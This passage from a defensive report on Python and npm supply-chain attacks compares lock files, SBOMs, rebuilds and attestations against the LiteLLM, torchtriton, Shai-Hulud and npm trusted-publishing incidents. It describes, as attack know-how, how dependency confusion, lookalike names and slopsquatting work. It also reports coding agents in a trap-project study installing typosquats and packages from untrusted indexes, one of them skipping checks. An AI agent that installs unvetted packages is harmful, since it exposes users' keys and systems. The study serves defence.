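A rebuild from the official tag would therefore have differed from the published package even without an attack. Someone who compared only the hashes would have had no reason to treat 1.107.0 differently from the clean releases before it. Comparing the files would have revealed far more, because all seven wheels contained three files that were missing from the official source, including two startup files that Python loads automatically. A normalised comparison that followed the rule of never ignoring startup files would have kept these differences.

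The malicious folder was also missing from the source distribution. A wheel rebuilt from that archive alone could not have contained the three files, so even this weaker kind of rebuild should have failed or produced a different wheel.

Existing rebuild tools would still have struggled, because by October LiteLLM's build included compiled Rust code. A simpler program could have helped without needing a compiler, by listing the files in each wheel and reporting any startup file that was absent from the repository.

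#### Whether the release had a valid attestation

The public reports do not establish whether the PyPI files had a PyPI attestation. The project's real pipeline built, signed and published the release, and Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, concludes that its signature and origin looked correct. Park confirms that the project used trusted publishing and image signing, but neither a container signature nor a trusted upload is a PyPI attestation.

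If the files had an attestation, it would probably have been valid, because LiteLLM's usual workflow published them. A reader would also have had to inspect the altered release repository to discover that the source came from somewhere else. An attestation that recorded the source repository separately could have exposed the extra hyphen in the repository's name, but only to a user whose checks required the exact name.

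#### What it took and whom it reached

The malicious code collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, browser passwords and tokens for AI tools. On servers that ran LiteLLM's proxy, it also took the stored keys for AI providers. Martin reports that the cloud security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Park cautions that this figure includes copies fetched by mirrors and build caches, so it is not a count of infected machines. By late October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

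LiteLLM would have had about 175,000 installs during the 1 hour and 43 minutes that version 1.107.0 was on PyPI if installs had continued at the March rate of 1,700 a minute. The 49,000 malicious downloads would be 28% of that. PyPI estimated that 40–50% of installs in March fetched the latest version. The lower share may mean that more users had started pinning versions, but the evidence is weak because the normal install rate could also have changed over the summer.

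LiteLLM counted people as affected if they installed the package during the attack without pinning its version, so a lock file from the day before would have kept 1.107.0 out. Cornelißen recommends lock files with hashes for this reason. Container users needed equivalent protection in October, because the compromised pipeline also built the official images, which had been safe in March. General tags such as "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to malicious copies, but users who requested an image by its hash continued to get the one they had chosen.

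LiteLLM advised public users to stay on 1.106.2 or another earlier version for the time being, while it was already giving enterprise customers a fix for a separate vulnerability that it planned to disclose on 27 October. Users who pinned the old version in response to the attack and then forgot about it would have kept that vulnerability.

During the clean-up, checking the installed version with the usual command, `pip show litellm`, ran the malicious code again, because the code ran whenever Python started. Cornelißen suggests searching the disk for the files by name instead. An SBOM generator written in Python would also have run the code if somebody used it in the infected environment. A company with a saved SBOM could have looked up the version without touching the machine, and the record would have survived container restarts, which LiteLLM warns can erase traces of the attack.

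### MemTensor and Shai-Hulud

In September 2026, attackers compromised software from MemTensor, which makes a memory system for language models and AI agents. Zanki (2026) reports in *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* that they altered packages on two registries, MemoryOS on PyPI and a plugin on npm. Each delivered compiled programs that stole developers' secrets.

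A company that kept SBOMs only for its Python software could have found MemoryOS and missed the npm plugin. Lock files would have helped too, but the company would have needed one for each package manager. It remains unclear how the attackers got in, how long the releases were available and how many people downloaded them. It is also unclear whether the programs were in MemTensor's source repository, which would determine whether a rebuild could have exposed them.

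Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading program, appeared on npm in September 2025. It stole developers' npm and GitHub tokens and their cloud credentials, then used the npm tokens to publish infected versions of other packages that the same developers maintained. CISA counted more than 500 compromised packages that month, and a second wave followed in November.

Lock files still work against a worm of this kind, because every infected package is a new version. Companies have to repeat their SBOM searches as researchers identify more bad versions. Rebuilding should expose releases that the worm published directly from stolen accounts, because their contents would differ from the code in the repositories. But reviewers would face hundreds of real alarms in a few days, on top of the usual false ones.

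### Whether the checks could have come in time

Attackers need very little time when a package is popular:

| Release | Upload to first report | Upload to removal or quarantine | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| ultralytics 8.3.41 | – | About 12 hours | – |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1 h 19 min | 2 h 32 min | Over 119,000 |
| telnyx | 1 h 45 min | 3 h 42 min | – |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | 26 min | 1 h 43 min | About 49,000 |

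Computers can rebuild many packages within these periods. Dietrich and White made about 21,000 rebuild attempts in 24 days on one machine, averaging less than two minutes each. Many attempts failed early, so a successful build would usually take longer, and large compiled packages can take hours. Still, an automatic rebuild of a package like LiteLLM could plausibly have finished before the first user report in March.

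Someone would then have had to act on the result. The table below estimates how many downloads each release would have had if PyPI had withdrawn it sooner, assuming a steady download rate.

| Time until withdrawal | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | About 7,800 | About 4,800 |
| 1 hour | About 47,000 | About 28,500 |
| Actual time | Over 119,000 | About 49,000 |

The ten-minute figures hold only if PyPI automatically withdraws a package whenever a rebuild differs. At today's rates of harmless mismatches, PyPI would block thousands of legitimate releases. If a person had to check each mismatch first, the delay would be closer to the 30 to 60 minutes that Solarin and colleagues needed for each one. However, a new startup file that steals passwords should be quicker to recognise than an obscure difference between build tools.

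In October, Upwind's researcher reported the attack after 26 minutes, faster than a rebuild and a human review would usually be. Rebuilding would have helped more in March, when the first report took three times as long and depended partly on the attackers' bug. It would have helped most with ultralytics 8.3.41, which was online overnight.

Slow rebuilds would matter less if installers waited for a matching result before installing a release. They would need another rule, such as a cooldown, for the many packages that fail to rebuild.

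SBOM searches have a different deadline, because they are useful until the attacker uses the stolen keys. In October, Upwind reported the attack at 12:06 UTC, and the attacker was testing stolen Amazon logins by about 16:10. A company that reacted to the report had up to four hours to find its affected systems and replace their keys. Searching a good set of SBOMs takes minutes, but emailing every team to ask whether they use LiteLLM may take longer than four hours.

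The SBOMs would have had to be very recent, since one made on 20 October could not list version 1.107.0. A company would need to record each package installation as it happens on every machine, including short-lived build machines.

A lock file keeps a team from installing a newly published malicious release, except when the team updates the file. A team that updated its lock file once a day, at a random time, and always took the newest version of LiteLLM would have had about an 11% chance of picking up a malicious release on 24 March and a 7% chance on 21 October. With one update a week, the chances for those weeks fall to about 1.5% and 1%. A team that installs the latest version in every automated build takes this risk many times a day.

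### The cases compared

In the table below, D marks a result documented in reports on the incident, and I marks one inferred from how the defence works. The lock file was made before the attack. "SBOM before installation" means checking a list of components against known bad versions before anyone has reported the compromised release. The rebuild starts from the official repository. Its D results are based on comparing the package with its source, because nobody reported a full independent rebuild during the attacks.

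An unusually detailed SBOM, listing every file inside LiteLLM's wheels, could have been more useful before installation than the table suggests. A reviewer comparing 1.107.0 with the previous version might have noticed the new startup files. CISA's minimum does not require that level of detail.

| Attack | Lock file with hashes | SBOM before installation | SBOM after disclosure | Independent rebuild | Provenance attestation |
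|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | Blocks it (I) | No warning (I) | Finds recorded installs (I) | Shows a difference (D) | Valid, so no warning (D) |
| Ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 | Blocks it (I) | No warning (I) | Finds recorded installs (I) | Shows a difference (I) | Missing, which is a warning (D) |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Blocks it (D, from fixed versions) | No warning (I) | Finds recorded installs, but may miss build machines (I) | Shows a difference (I, from clean source) | Probably missing from earlier releases too, so little warning (I) |
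| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Blocks it (D, from fixed versions) | No warning (I) | Finds recorded installs (I) | Shows a difference (D) | Presence unsettled; probably no warning (I) |
| MemTensor | Blocks it (I) | No warning (I) | Finds recorded installs if SBOMs cover PyPI and npm (I) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Shai-Hulud | Blocks it (I) | No warning (I) | Finds recorded installs, with repeated searches (I) | Shows a difference for direct uploads (I) | Missing, a warning if the project normally has them (I) |

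## Lookalike, invented and confused package names

In those attacks, victims asked for a genuine package and got a malicious release of it. An attacker who cannot take over a popular package needs only a free registry account to publish a separate one and wait for people or installers to choose it by mistake.

### How people and installers pick the wrong package

Typosquatting can exploit a typing mistake, such as `tranformers` for `transformers`, but many lookalike names exploit faulty memory. In *Beyond Typosquatting*, Neupane, Holmes and colleagues (2023) sorted 1,232 documented attacks into 13 categories. Some attackers reordered the words in a name (`nmap-python` for `python-nmap`) or used a similar term (`bzip` for `bz2file`). More than half of the attacks, 722, came from one campaign that changed the hyphens and underscores in package names on the Ruby registry. PyPI treats those characters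 as equivalent, which blocks some of these tricks, but removing the hyphen still makes a new name, so `azurecore` and `azure-core` are different packages.

People often choose plausible but wrong package names. For example, sklearn is a harmless placeholder on PyPI that tells users to install the real machine-learning library, scikit-learn. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) reports that the placeholder had about 1.77 million downloads in a month.

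Dependency confusion exploits how an installer chooses between packages with the same name. Suppose a company keeps a private package called billing-tools on its own index, a server that lists packages for pip, and uses pip's `--extra-index-url` option to search both that index and PyPI. Pip then picks the highest version it finds in either place (SLSA, 2024). If an attacker learns the private name and publishes billing-tools 99.0 on PyPI, pip will choose it over the company's version 2.3. The researcher Alex Birsan made the technique famous in 2021. Sonatype, a software security company, reports that it worked on more than 35 large firms and earned Birsan $130,000 in rewards.

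Language models are another source of wrong names because they sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can ask the same models programming questions, collect the invented names and register them. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

### A lookalike that passes every check

Suppose an attacker registers word-split on PyPI to imitate wordsplit, the invented package that the answers service needs. The attacker copies the genuine code, adds a few lines that steal cloud keys, and puts everything in a public repository. They make the build reproducible and publish through trusted publishing, with an attestation. A developer then types the wrong name, and the next SBOM for answers contains this entry:

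```json
{
  "type": "library",
  "name": "word-split", "version": "1.0.3",
  "purl": "pkg:pypi/word-split@1.0.3",
  "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "5fd0...93ac" } ]
}
```

Every field in the malicious package's SBOM is correct. Anyone who independently rebuilds the package from the attacker's repository gets a wheel with the same hash, because the malicious lines are in the source.

| Check | Result | Reason |
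|---|---|---|
| Lock file with hashes | Passes | The developer locked the hash of word-split |
| SBOM hash comparison | Passes | The company has the file that the SBOM lists |
| Independent rebuild | Matches | The attacker published the true source |
| Provenance attestation | Valid | It correctly names the attacker's repository |

These checks compare a package with claims about that package, so they cannot show that the developer wanted wordsplit. SLSA makes a similar point about typosquatting. Tools cannot detect which package a developer intended to install, so they can only display information about the chosen one, and the attacker may have written that information.

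An attacker can publish an exact copy of the genuine package and add the malicious code in a later update. *ConfuGuard* (Jiang, Çakar and colleagues, 2025) found that 32 of 240 npm packages from confirmed attacks (13.3%) became malicious five or more days after their first release. A careful review on the day a developer adds a package would have missed those. A cooldown would still delay the malicious update, because the waiting period starts again with each release.

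### The torchtriton attack

Dependency confusion affected PyTorch in December 2022. Its nightly builds, which are test versions with the latest changes, needed a package called torchtriton. PyTorch distributed this package from its own index, and somebody registered the same name on PyPI.

PyTorch (2022) told anyone who had installed the nightly Linux packages with pip between 25 and 30 December to uninstall them immediately. It had learned of the attack at about 16:40 GMT on 30 December. PyTorch explains that pip installed the malicious copy because PyPI "takes precedence". SLSA gives the more exact explanation that pip chooses the highest version, so an attacker can get a malicious copy installed by giving it a large enough version number.

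The malicious package contained a program that collected environment variables, SSH keys, the computer's list of user accounts and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. It sent them out disguised as DNS queries, the requests computers make to look up internet addresses. The program ran only when code imported the triton package, which PyTorch did not do by default. Bagmar and Saraf therefore overstate the damage in describing it as stealing from everyone who ran the standard install. PyTorch's notice gives no download count and does not show how many people installed or ran the package. Users of the stable version were not affected.

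PyTorch replaced the torchtriton dependency with pytorch-triton and registered a dummy package on PyPI so that nobody could repeat the attack. It also withdrew all nightly packages that depended on torchtriton and asked PyPI to delete the malicious version and transfer the name.

The uploader claimed to have had no malicious intent and to have deleted the data, according to Wiz (2022), but victims still had to replace their keys. HiddenLayer's *Supply Chain Threats* (2023) finds the uploader's claim hard to reconcile with the theft of SSH keys and password files.

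#### Which defences would have helped

A lock file with hashes from before 25 December would have rejected the PyPI copy. But people who use nightly builds want new versions, and anyone who updated the lock file that week could have recorded the malicious package's hash.

After the disclosure, an SBOM search for torchtriton would have found both the genuine and the malicious copies, since they had the same name. A company would have needed the version, the wheel's hash or the index address to tell them apart. The hash PyTorch published was for the malicious program inside the package, so it would not match an SBOM that recorded only the hash of the whole wheel.

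A rebuild from PyTorch's own source should have differed from the PyPI copy, but a rebuild from the source listed in that copy could have matched it if the uploader had published the code. The tools that Dietrich and White tested would not have attempted either rebuild, because they skip packages with compiled code.

SLSA recommends a policy that ties each internal package to the repository and build system it must come from. The installer checks each package's provenance attestation against this policy and rejects packages that don't match. Such a policy could have stopped torchtriton, because PyTorch knew in advance who should publish it. It cannot stop word-split, because a developer who has just chosen an unfamiliar package has no earlier record of its proper source.

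### How common such packages are

Malicious packages make up a small share of new uploads. *MalGuard* (2025) scanned all 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI between 21 December 2024 and 28 January 2025. It flagged 144, and reviewers confirmed 113 of them as malicious, or about one upload in 570. The count includes malware of every kind and excludes any that the scanner missed.

Many malicious packages have names that imitate those of legitimate ones. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports 219 newly discovered malicious packages on PyPI, most of them lookalikes. Together they had 39,420 downloads in three months, an average of 180 each. Some of those downloads probably came from mirrors and security scanners, so each package probably had few victims. By comparison, the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026 had more than 119,000 downloads in two and a half hours. Typosquatters make up for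 low download counts by publishing many packages. In March 2024, PyPI temporarily stopped accepting new packages after a mass upload of typosquats, according to *CHASE* (2026).

Some malicious packages stay on PyPI for years. *CHASE* describes one that stole Amazon cloud credentials and was available from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads. Removing a package from PyPI does not end the risk, because other servers keep copies. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* reports more than 4,500 malicious packages on major PyPI mirrors.

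Wrong names also persist in other people's projects. Bagmar and Saraf found `tdqm`, a typosquat of the progress-bar package tqdm, in more than 960 requirements.txt files on GitHub. The count is rough and includes copies of the same project. Anyone who installs from one of these files will get the wrong package without mistyping anything.

### How well detectors recognise lookalikes

The simplest detectors count how many letters separate a new name from a popular one. They work poorly on short names, which nearly always resemble other names. *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (2019) says that comparing pairs of short names to find typosquats is "bound to be fruitless". *SpellBound* (2020) used narrower rules about likely mistakes and limited warnings to about one in 200 downloads on PyPI and one in 1,000 on npm. It recognised about 60% of the attacks that npm had classed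 as typosquatting.

Newer detectors also use a package's contents or its metadata, such as its maintainers and release history. In *AgentGuard*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared their detector with two earlier ones. Below, "documented attacks" are a collection of mostly well-known cases, and "production cases" are packages that security analysts had sorted while using such a detector.

| Detector | Evidence used | Documented attacks: found | Harmless packages flagged | Production cases: found | Harmless packages flagged |
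|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typomind | Names | 68% | 16% | 31% | 31% |
| ConfuGuard | Names and metadata | 82% | 38% | 53% | 49% |
| AgentGuard | Names, metadata and contents | 92% | 5% | 64% | 14% |

All three did worse on the production cases, which are closer to what a security team would face. Jiang and colleagues say that using metadata cut ConfuGuard's false-positive rate from 77% to 13%, but they measured this on the older collection. In their production data, ConfuGuard flagged 532 of the 1,023 packages counted as harmless. Some of these may not have been harmless, because analysts had not reviewed every package that might turn malicious later.

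In three months of use across six registries, ConfuGuard found 301 packages that analysts confirmed as threats. Only 63 contained malware. Another 230 had deceptive names and might have become malicious later.

A registry would get many more false alarms per attack found than there were in these tests, because most of its uploads are harmless. If one upload in 570 is malicious and AgentGuard performs as it did on the production cases, it would raise about 125 false alarms for every attack it found. The real number should be lower, since most new packages resemble a popular one less closely than those in the test did.

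Attackers can also forge much of the metadata, for example by copying another package's description. Li and colleagues simulated this by making malicious packages look well maintained. A detector that used only names and easily forged metadata found 91% of the documented attacks before the forgery and 11% after it. Another version stayed at 90% using names, comparisons with other packages and the package's age, which is hard to forge.

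### Package names that language models invent

The main study of invented names is *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave 16 models programming questions from Stack Overflow and tasks based on descriptions of popular packages, which produced 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. To find which packages the code needed, they read its install commands and asked the model. They checked each name against lists of all packages on PyPI and npm.

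The models named packages 2.23 million times, and in 19.7% of cases the package did not exist. These cases included 205,474 different invented names. The rate of invented packages was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%.

An attacker needs invented names that come up repeatedly. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name appeared in all ten answers, while in 39% it did not appear again. Only one of the 16 models produced any given name in 81% of cases.

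Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026:

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% |

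These rates are close to those of the best models in 2024, and DeepSeek, whose weights are public, no longer lags behind the commercial models. The questions had been public for over a year, so some may have been in the models' training data, which would make the rates look too low. But the models could not look anything up, whereas coding agents often can.

Smaller open models still invent far more names. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found an average package hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models. Retrieval, which gives the model relevant information before it answers, cut this to 11.5%.

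All five models in Churilov's study invented the same 104 names, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. Yet few people seem to be registering such names. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 (about 1%) appeared on a registry within roughly six months. At least one of those packages contained malware, but Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or defenders. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously been used for malware.

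Invented package names can attract real demand. A researcher registered a commonly invented Python package name with no code behind it and recorded more than 30,000 downloads in three months, according to tianpan.co's *The Package Your Agent Hallucinated Now Exists* (2026).

Checking that a package exists gives only partial protection, because an attacker may have already registered the name. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested coding models that run on a user's own computer and found that half of the names they flagged as invented were already on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects.

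### Coding agents that install packages

A developer who reads a model's suggestion may notice a strange package name, but a coding agent, a program that lets a model run commands, may install the package without asking. Bagmar and Saraf tested nine agents, each a different combination of a model and a harness (the software that runs the model's commands). They asked each agent to set up a Python project whose files contained a trap.

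The agents corrected obvious typosquats such as tranformers in nearly every run, but more often accepted names that differed from the real name only in a separator, such as azurecore. They did much worse with correctly named packages from the wrong source. Almost all of them installed packages from an untrusted index when the project's instructions specified it.

The harness mattered as much as the model. One model caught an untrusted index on the local computer in all 10 runs with one harness, but in only 9 of 30 with another. The second harness did better when the untrusted index was on the web. One agent installed tdqm and, when asked later whether it had verified the package, described in full the checks it had skipped.

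Telling agents to watch for security problems helped only with the kind of problem the instructions named. A separate program that checked names, sources and versions before each installation prevented most of the remaining problems. *YUL* (2026) checks even earlier, blocking an invented package before the agent can add it to the project's list of dependencies.

### Using an SBOM to find a wrong name

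An SBOM is more useful against lookalikes when a company compares it with other information, such as a list of approved packages, and reports any component that is not on the list. This check would report word-split even though every field in its SBOM entry is correct. The list should also include the index each package must come from, since the wrong torchtriton would have passed a check of names alone.

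Somebody still has to approve new packages, and a tired reviewer may misread word-split just as the developer did. Approval also does not protect against attackers who later take over the genuine package.

A tool can help the reviewer by looking up each new component's age, downloads and publisher. It should use the registry, because the producer named in an SBOM may be whatever the package's author wrote. If word-split is nine days old and its publisher has no other packages, the reviewer has good reason to stop. Age is only a warning sign, however, because many legitimate packages are new, and the credential stealer that *CHASE* describes was more than three years old when somebody discovered it.

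Comparing successive SBOMs can expose a mistyped name. If wordsplit is replaced by word-split in a new release, a simple rule can flag the new name as closely resembling the old one. This should cause far fewer false alarms than searching a whole registry, because the tool compares new names with the company's few hundred existing components instead of the roughly 857,000 names on PyPI. The rule would not help if word-split were the first package of its kind in the project.

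All these checks need to happen before installation. In *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, 94.4% of the malicious packages ran their code during installation, so an SBOM made from the finished system would come too late to protect the machine's keys. A team can instead generate the SBOM from a proposed lock file and check it before installing anything.

### Controlling where names lead

The most reliable way to prevent dependency confusion is to have the installer use only one index. A company can run its own index, with its private packages and copies of approved public ones. SLSA calls this managed ingestion. The index can delay new releases, flag public packages whose names clash with private ones, and scan for lookalikes before developers can install them.

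The company then has to maintain the index, and many projects are set up to use more than one. Bagmar and Saraf found the address of PyTorch's index for GPU packages in more than 10,000 requirements.txt files, and `--extra-index-url` in about 6,900. A project can also quietly override the company's settings. In two of their tests, a line in requirements.txt or a setting in a build file redirected the installer to another index. The company could prevent this by blocking direct access from its network to outside indexes.

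Companies can also register their private names on the public registry, as PyTorch did with its dummy package. This works only while every private name is also registered publicly. If a team creates a private package on Monday and registers the public name on Friday, somebody else has four days to take that name.

Reserved namespaces remove most of that work. On npm, a company can claim a prefix such as @company, and only its own accounts can publish under it. PyPI package names have no such prefix. Even on npm, attackers can imitate a company's prefix. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) found malicious npm packages under @ibm-ptc and @swiggy-private, which look like internal namespaces of IBM and the food delivery company Swiggy. Model names on Hugging Face include the publisher's name, which attackers can also imitate. ConfuGuard flagged a suspicious copy of a Mistral language model from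 an account called TheBlock, which differs only in its last two letters from TheBloke, whose version had 92,000 downloads a month.

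## When the registry or its publishing system is compromised

In the attacks described so far, PyPI and npm worked as designed. Someone uploaded a malicious file through an account or workflow that had permission, and the registry delivered it unchanged. Attackers could also compromise the registry itself by taking over its servers or staff accounts, or by exploiting a mistake in its rules about who may publish.

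Nobody appears to have documented a takeover of PyPI's or npm's servers. *PEP 458* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues, 2013), a proposal for signing PyPI's list of files, describes a break-in in January 2013 that destroyed python.org's wikis but did not reach PyPI. In the online discussion of the proposal, a member of Python's security response team knew of nobody who had corrupted PyPI's stored data, whereas people uploaded malicious packages every day. That comment is several years old, but it fits a later survey of 18 open-source compromises from 2024 and 2025, none of which began with a break-in at a registry. According to Willison (2026), the survey's author, Filippo Valsorda, traced five to phishing, about five to stolen long-lived credentials, four to insecure GitHub workflows, three to maintainers who gave control to the wrong person, and one to an expired domain name.

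Mistakes in publishing rules are better documented, and attackers have exploited at least one. In May 2022 an attacker bought the expired email domain of the maintainer of ctx, a PyPI package that had not been updated since 2014. PyPI still trusted the old email address, which let the attacker take over the account and publish a version that stole cloud keys. PyPI now stops trusting an address when its domain expires, and withdrew trust from more than 1,800 addresses in the first months of this policy.

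Other mistakes were found before anyone is known to have abused them. PyPI (2025) found that some people removed from an organisation could still publish through its teams, but a full audit found no unauthorised actions. A later audit by the security company Trail of Bits made 14 findings. According to Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source security, one was that a team could keep its access to a project after the project moved to another organisation. Database records showed that this had never happened.

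### What a subverted registry could change

Suppose attackers control PyPI's servers and replace the wheel of wordsplit 1.0.3, the invented package whose genuine hash is `e83b...5a10`. If they also replace the hash on the registry's page, pip installs the malicious wheel without reporting an error.

The attackers could also hide a release that fixes a security flaw, without changing any files, so that users stay on the vulnerable version. Or they could publish a malicious release with a false upload date, so that pip treats it as old enough to pass a cooldown.

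| Defence | Replaced file and hash | Hidden security release | Malicious release with a false date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock file made earlier | pip rejects the file | No warning | Keeps it out until the next update |
| SBOM with hashes from the registry | A warning only if the SBOM is older than the swap | No warning | No warning |
| Rebuild from a separate repository | Shows a difference | No warning, because the old release still matches | Shows a difference if the source is clean |
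| Public log of signatures | No valid entry for the new file | May show that a newer release exists | No valid entry, or one with the true date |

Rebuilding a package from source can detect malicious code added by the attackers only if the rebuilder gets the source repository's address from somewhere other than the registry. Otherwise the attackers can supply the address of a repository that contains their malicious code, and the rebuilt package will match the published one.

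A careful attacker might send the malicious wheel to one company and the genuine one to everyone else. A rebuilder would then download the genuine wheel and report a match, but the company's lock file would still protect it.

On npm, an attacker can change which version of a package counts as the latest without controlling the registry's servers. "Latest" is a movable label, and GitHub's *Opt-in dist-tag permissions for npm trusted publishing* (2026) describes a new permission, off by default, that lets a publishing workflow move it. An attacker who could move the label but not publish could still give new users an old version with a known flaw. PyPI has no such label, because pip picks the highest version on the registry's list.

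### The Update Framework

The Update Framework (TUF) is a design for signing a repository's list of files as well as the files themselves. Signing the files alone is not enough, because an old, vulnerable release has a valid signature too. TUF divides the work among four roles, each with its own keys:

| Role | What its signed file contains | What it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys that each role may use | Continued use of a stolen key |
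| Targets | The hash and size of each package file | Replaced files |
| Snapshot | The current version of every targets file | Mixtures of old and new lists |
| Timestamp | The latest snapshot, with a short expiry time | Hidden updates |

An installer starts with a copy of the root file. It fetches the timestamp file, checks its signature and expiry time, and uses it to find the current snapshot. The snapshot identifies the right targets file, which contains the wheel's hash. If an attacker keeps sending old files to hide an update, the timestamp soon expires and the installer reports an error.

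A role can require several signatures. If the root role needs three of five keys, a thief with two cannot produce a valid new root file. The owners keep these keys offline so that after a break-in they can still revoke and replace the keys on the servers.

PEP 458 would give PyPI only part of this protection. PyPI would sign each upload automatically, so its servers would have to hold the signing keys, and an attacker who controlled those servers could sign malicious files. Kuppusamy and colleagues therefore limit the proposal to protecting against attacks on copies of PyPI and on the network that delivers its files. A companion proposal, PEP 480, would have developers sign their own packages. This would protect against a takeover of PyPI itself, but developers would have to look after their keys.

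Neither proposal would have stopped the LiteLLM releases, which reached PyPI as valid uploads. This may explain why PEP 458 has moved slowly. One of its developers wrote in *PEP 458 current status and next steps (feedback requested)* that nobody had formally reviewed the code because the changes were so complex. EuroPython's *It's happening* (2024) reported that the proposal, then a decade old, was still not in production. Its status in February 2026 was "Accepted", a step short of "Final", and PyPI does not appear to have launched it since. npm does not appear to use TUF for its list of packages either.

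### Transparency logs

A transparency log is a public list to which the operator can add entries but from which it cannot remove or change any without detection. Most logs arrange the hashes of their entries in a tree. With four entries, whose hashes are h1 to h4, the calculation is:

```
h12  = hash(h1, h2)
h34  = hash(h3, h4)
root = hash(h12, h34)
```

Changing any entry changes the root. To prove that the second entry is in the log, the operator supplies h1 and h34. The user calculates the root from the entry and these two hashes, then compares it with the published root. In a log with a million entries, each proof needs only about 20 hashes. Outsiders, called monitors, save the published roots and check that each new one extends the last. Monitors also compare their saved roots with one another's, in case the operator shows different logs to different people.

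The Go language uses a log of this kind for its packages. Go's installer checks a new package's hash against a public checksum database, so an attacker who wanted to send one company a malicious copy would have to publish that copy's hash there. Transparency.dev, a community site about these logs, applies the same technology to an encryption key server to hold its operator accountable.

PyPI and npm log only signed packages, sending their provenance attestations to Sigstore's public log. PyPI's standard GitHub publishing tool has created attestations by default since October 2024. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook reports that trusted publishing has since passed 50,000 projects but accounts for only a little over 20% of uploads. npm creates attestations automatically for trusted publishing from GitHub or GitLab if the repository and package are public. A missing log entry is therefore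 normal for most files and is not evidence of a swap.

Users also need to know who should have signed a package, and they usually learn this from the registry. A compromised registry could list the attacker's repository as the rightful publisher. Woodruff (2024), in *Imagining a zero-trust future for PyPI*, judged that attestations had not yet meaningfully reduced the trust users must place in PyPI. One remedy is to record the expected publisher in advance, which the pylock.toml format allows, according to bernat.tech.

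Signatures from package authors would further reduce reliance on the registry. InfoQ (2026) reports that npm has declined to adopt them for a decade, arguing that they would deter contributors.

### The npm trusted publishing flaw

In 2026 the security company Bloom Security found that npm's trusted publishing could let a stranger publish new versions of someone else's package without stealing credentials. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reports that the exposed packages together had more than a million downloads a month.

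A maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and workflow may publish a package. The flaw was that npm stored the repository's address, such as chatlab/helper, and used it to identify the repository. GitHub also gives each repository and owner a permanent number and includes both numbers in the token that a workflow presents to npm, but npm ignored them.

If the owner of chatlab/helper renames the account to chatworks, the name chatlab becomes free. An attacker can then register it, create a repository called helper and add a workflow with the expected file name. GitHub correctly certifies that the workflow belongs to chatlab/helper, and npm accepts its upload. As in the ctx attack, a registry trusted a name that could pass to a new owner.

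GitHub blocks the reuse of some popular names, but Bloom counted only names an attacker could claim. Bloom carried out the whole attack on its own package.

*GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the attack worked only if the repository had never published a version of the package through npm's system. Maintainers can easily leave such unused publishing permissions in place because npm does not check a configuration when they save it.

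Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub, which owns npm, announced the fix on 2 October. A new configuration now expires unless it is used to publish successfully within 48 hours. The first successful upload ties it to the repository's permanent identity, so anyone who later takes over the repository's name cannot use it. An attacker would have to claim the name within those 48 hours. Nobody knows whether anyone exploited the flaw before the fix.

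A lock file made earlier would have kept out a version published this way. A provenance attestation would have been valid and would have listed chatlab/helper, the address users expected, so a check of the name alone would have passed. A rebuild from the attacker's repository could also have matched the published version, so only a rebuild from the project's real repository, now under chatworks, would have exposed malicious code.

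AI agents can increase the damage from such flaws by installing packages without a person looking at them. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports Bloom's estimate that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and up to 350 on a developer's. Bloom also blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages, though exposed packages are not necessarily malicious.

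#### When the right repository publishes malware

Checking permanent identities does not help if attackers get into the genuine workflow. In May 2026, attackers extracted one of the short-lived tokens that npm's documentation says "cannot be extracted or reused". According to SLSA (2026), they poisoned the cache of TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries, to run code in its workflow. They then read the token from the machine's memory and published directly to npm.

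A few weeks later, attackers used a maintainer's account to add a false release workflow to temporary branches of a Red Hat project. They published more than 30 npm packages containing a self-spreading credential stealer. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* points out that the packages had valid provenance and that npm's trusted publishing accepted them.

npm's strongest answer is staged publishing. The workflow submits a version, and a maintainer then approves it with a second proof of identity, such as a security key. Under rules in GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), nobody can approve the version until npm has finished scanning it for malware. This would have put a person between the stolen token and the public in both attacks, if the projects had allowed their workflows only to stage releases. The maintainer still has to notice that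 something is wrong, and an attacker who also controls the maintainer's second factor can approve the release.

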